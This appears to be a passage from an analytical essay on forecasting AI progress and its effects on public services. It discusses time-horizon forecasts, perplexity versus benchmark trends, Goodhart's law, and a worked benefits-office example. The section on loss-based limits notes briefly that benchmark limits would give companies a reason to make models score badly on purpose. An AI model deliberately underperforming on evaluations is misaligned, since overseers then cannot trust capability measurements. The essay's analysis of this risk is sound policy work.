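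Todd's early forecasts were often halfway between the long-run trend and the faster one that began in 2024. Extending the faster trend would have worked better, but in early 2025 nobody knew whether it would last. The record supports extrapolating capability trends, but it is less useful for choosing which past period to extrapolate from.

Cotra's forecasts show how hard that choice is. In January 2026, the long-run trend implied a 50% horizon of slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra's median guess was 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between about 15 and 40 hours. Then Opus 4.6 came out with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and in March Cotra raised the forecast to more than 100 hours. By November the best public models had reached 27 hours, so the January forecast looks much more accurate than the revision.

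This comparison isn't quite fair, because Kinniment and colleagues measured the 27-hour horizon on new tasks. Going from 12 hours to 27 is a little more than one doubling, but at METR's current rate of one every 3.6 months, there should have been two and a half in nine months. Either models get lower horizons on the new tasks than on the old ones, or the 12 hours, always a rough estimate, was too high. Cotra's revision can't be scored definitively without measurements of more models on both sets of tasks.

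### Do cost, load and trust have a record?

Todd's scoring also covers some economic outcomes. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd judges that they were right. Most also expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. There seems to be no comparable record of forecasts for the cost of a checked output, the load on public services or trust in institutions.

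An analyst can test a forecasting method by applying it to the data available at an earlier date and comparing the forecast with what happened. September submissions to the preprint server arXiv roughly doubled between 2016 and 2024. At that growth rate, arXiv would have received about 24,700 papers in September 2026. It received 40,363, so the forecast would have been almost 40% too low. This is one example, chosen because the figures are public, but it suggests that past submission volume is a poor guide to future volume when the effort needed to submit changes suddenly.

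Trust would have been much easier to forecast. Gallup's average confidence in American institutions was the same in June 2026 as in June 2022, so a forecast of no change would have been exactly right. But we would have learned little about AI from that forecast's accuracy, because AI may have had no effect on trust or other changes may have cancelled out its effect.

New forecasts of load could use the format of *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), which scores predictions about AI's abilities. In each category, the predictions pair a task that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year with a harder one that had about a 20% chance. A court could similarly forecast an 80% chance that its backlog will pass 5,000 cases and a 20% chance that it will pass 8,000. After several years, anyone could check whether events the court called 80% likely happened about 80% of the time.

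### When two indicators disagree

OpenAI's figures for log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, began improving about seven times as fast in early 2026. Two indices that combine capability benchmarks show no such acceleration. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which could make the two kinds of measure diverge.

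A simpler explanation for the jump itself, from LessWrong user gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then applied the accumulated research and computing power within months. If so, part of the improvement was catching up, and the new rate may not last. gw relies on public remarks and outside estimates, so this is also unproven. Still, the steady indices are a good reason to doubt that AI progress in general has sped up sevenfold.

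### When an indicator becomes a target

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. People find ways to improve the number without improving what it is meant to measure.

This problem may soon affect log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies set common limits based on loss and other measurements. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic by publishing the company's loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

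Loss measures a model after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. A company that had reached its limit on loss could put more effort into reinforcement learning and end up with a much more capable model at the same loss. Obeying the limit would therefore make loss a worse guide to capability. Adding a limit on benchmark scores would make this harder, but it would also give companies a reason to make their models score badly on purpose.

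When a high score brings customers or regulatory approval, a company has an incentive to raise its score, which it can do by training for the test or influencing what the test contains. Esposito and Zhang show in their model that the incentive to influence the test grows with the rewards for a good score and with the company's influence over the test's design. They recommend keeping the questions secret while publishing who wrote them, how the organisers check for leaks and when they retire old questions. However, secrecy prevents outsiders from finding faulty questions.

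Public services can reduce the problem by pairing indicators that are hard to game at the same time. An office can shorten its backlog by deciding cases carelessly, but re-examining a random sample of its decisions would then reveal more errors. The office must not know in advance which files the examiners will reopen, or it could take care with only those. Combining backlog and error rate into one score would weaken the protection, since a large gain in speed could hide a rise in errors.

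### Who controls the data

AI companies hold the data on training compute, loss and the automation of their own research. Kaplan acknowledges that they rarely share figures on loss. Even when they give an evaluator access, readers may not see the evidence, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed. Sarma and colleagues point out that a company has little reason to be the first to publish such figures, because they could help competitors or attract regulators. Sarma and colleagues suggest a joint commitment by the companies or an arrangement through government.

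Companies also control many of the claims about what their models can do. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) observe that most of the strongest claims of AI outperforming human experts come from the systems' makers. They give more weight to results that outsiders certified, such as Google DeepMind's gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. This is sensible, but outside certification matters less when anyone can repeat the test, as with a formal proof.

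Independent evaluators make choices too. METR says it measures some models late or skips them because its capacity is limited, so a gap in its chart may reflect a shortage of staff. Esposito and Zhang favour public funding for evaluation because a private test maker pays the full cost of a good test but receives only part of the benefit, and so will spend too little on quality.

Public agencies have records of requests, decisions and backlogs, but they usually can't tell which requests AI wrote. AI companies can see what people ask their models to write, but not what happens to the text afterwards. Combining the two sources would make it easier to estimate AI's share of a backlog, and this needn't involve personal data. For example, an AI company could publish monthly counts of how often people ask its models for help with benefit appeals, and an analyst could compare them with the number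 of appeals that arrived.

### Reading one set of indicators

Suppose an office that hears appeals about housing benefit collects these invented readings over a year:

| Indicator | Start of year | End of year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon of the best model | 10 hours | 40 hours |
| Price of a fixed benchmark score | $10 | $2 |
| Appeals received per month | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| Appeals decided per month | 1,000 | 1,050 |
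| Backlog | 2,000 | 4,100 |
| Public confidence in the office | 45% | 45% |

The office is giving appellants slower service. At the current rate of decisions, clearing the backlog would take 3.9 months, up from two. The backlog grew because appeals rose by 40%, not because the office lost capacity, since it decides 5% more appeals than before.

The readings don't show that AI caused the rise. Better and cheaper models make that plausible, but a rent increase or a change in the benefit rules could have had the same effect. To find out, the office could compare written appeals with a similar tick-box procedure, where AI is less useful.

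Steady confidence doesn't show that the office's decisions are still sound. Most people surveyed have probably never appealed, and those who have may not know whether the office decided correctly. A survey of 1,000 people could also miss a change of two or three points.

The most important missing reading is the error rate. Suppose the office re-examines 200 random decisions from the start of the year and 200 from the end, and finds 10 wrong in the first group. If it also finds 10 wrong in the second, the office is slow but as accurate as before, and it needs more staff or fewer weak appeals. If it finds 30, the staff have probably kept up their pace by checking less, and pressing them to decide faster would make things worse. The six readings in the table would be the same in both cases.

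A combined index would hide this. If every doubling or halving counted as one point, the office's index would gain 2 points for capability and 2.3 for price, lose 1 for the backlog and stay unchanged for trust. The total of +3.3 would suggest a good year, even though appellants were waiting almost twice as long.

The office could instead have decided in January to bring in temporary staff and re-examine 200 decisions if the wait exceeded three months. If appeals and decisions rose steadily, the wait would have passed three months in September. The office could then have acted without first establishing whether AI was the cause.
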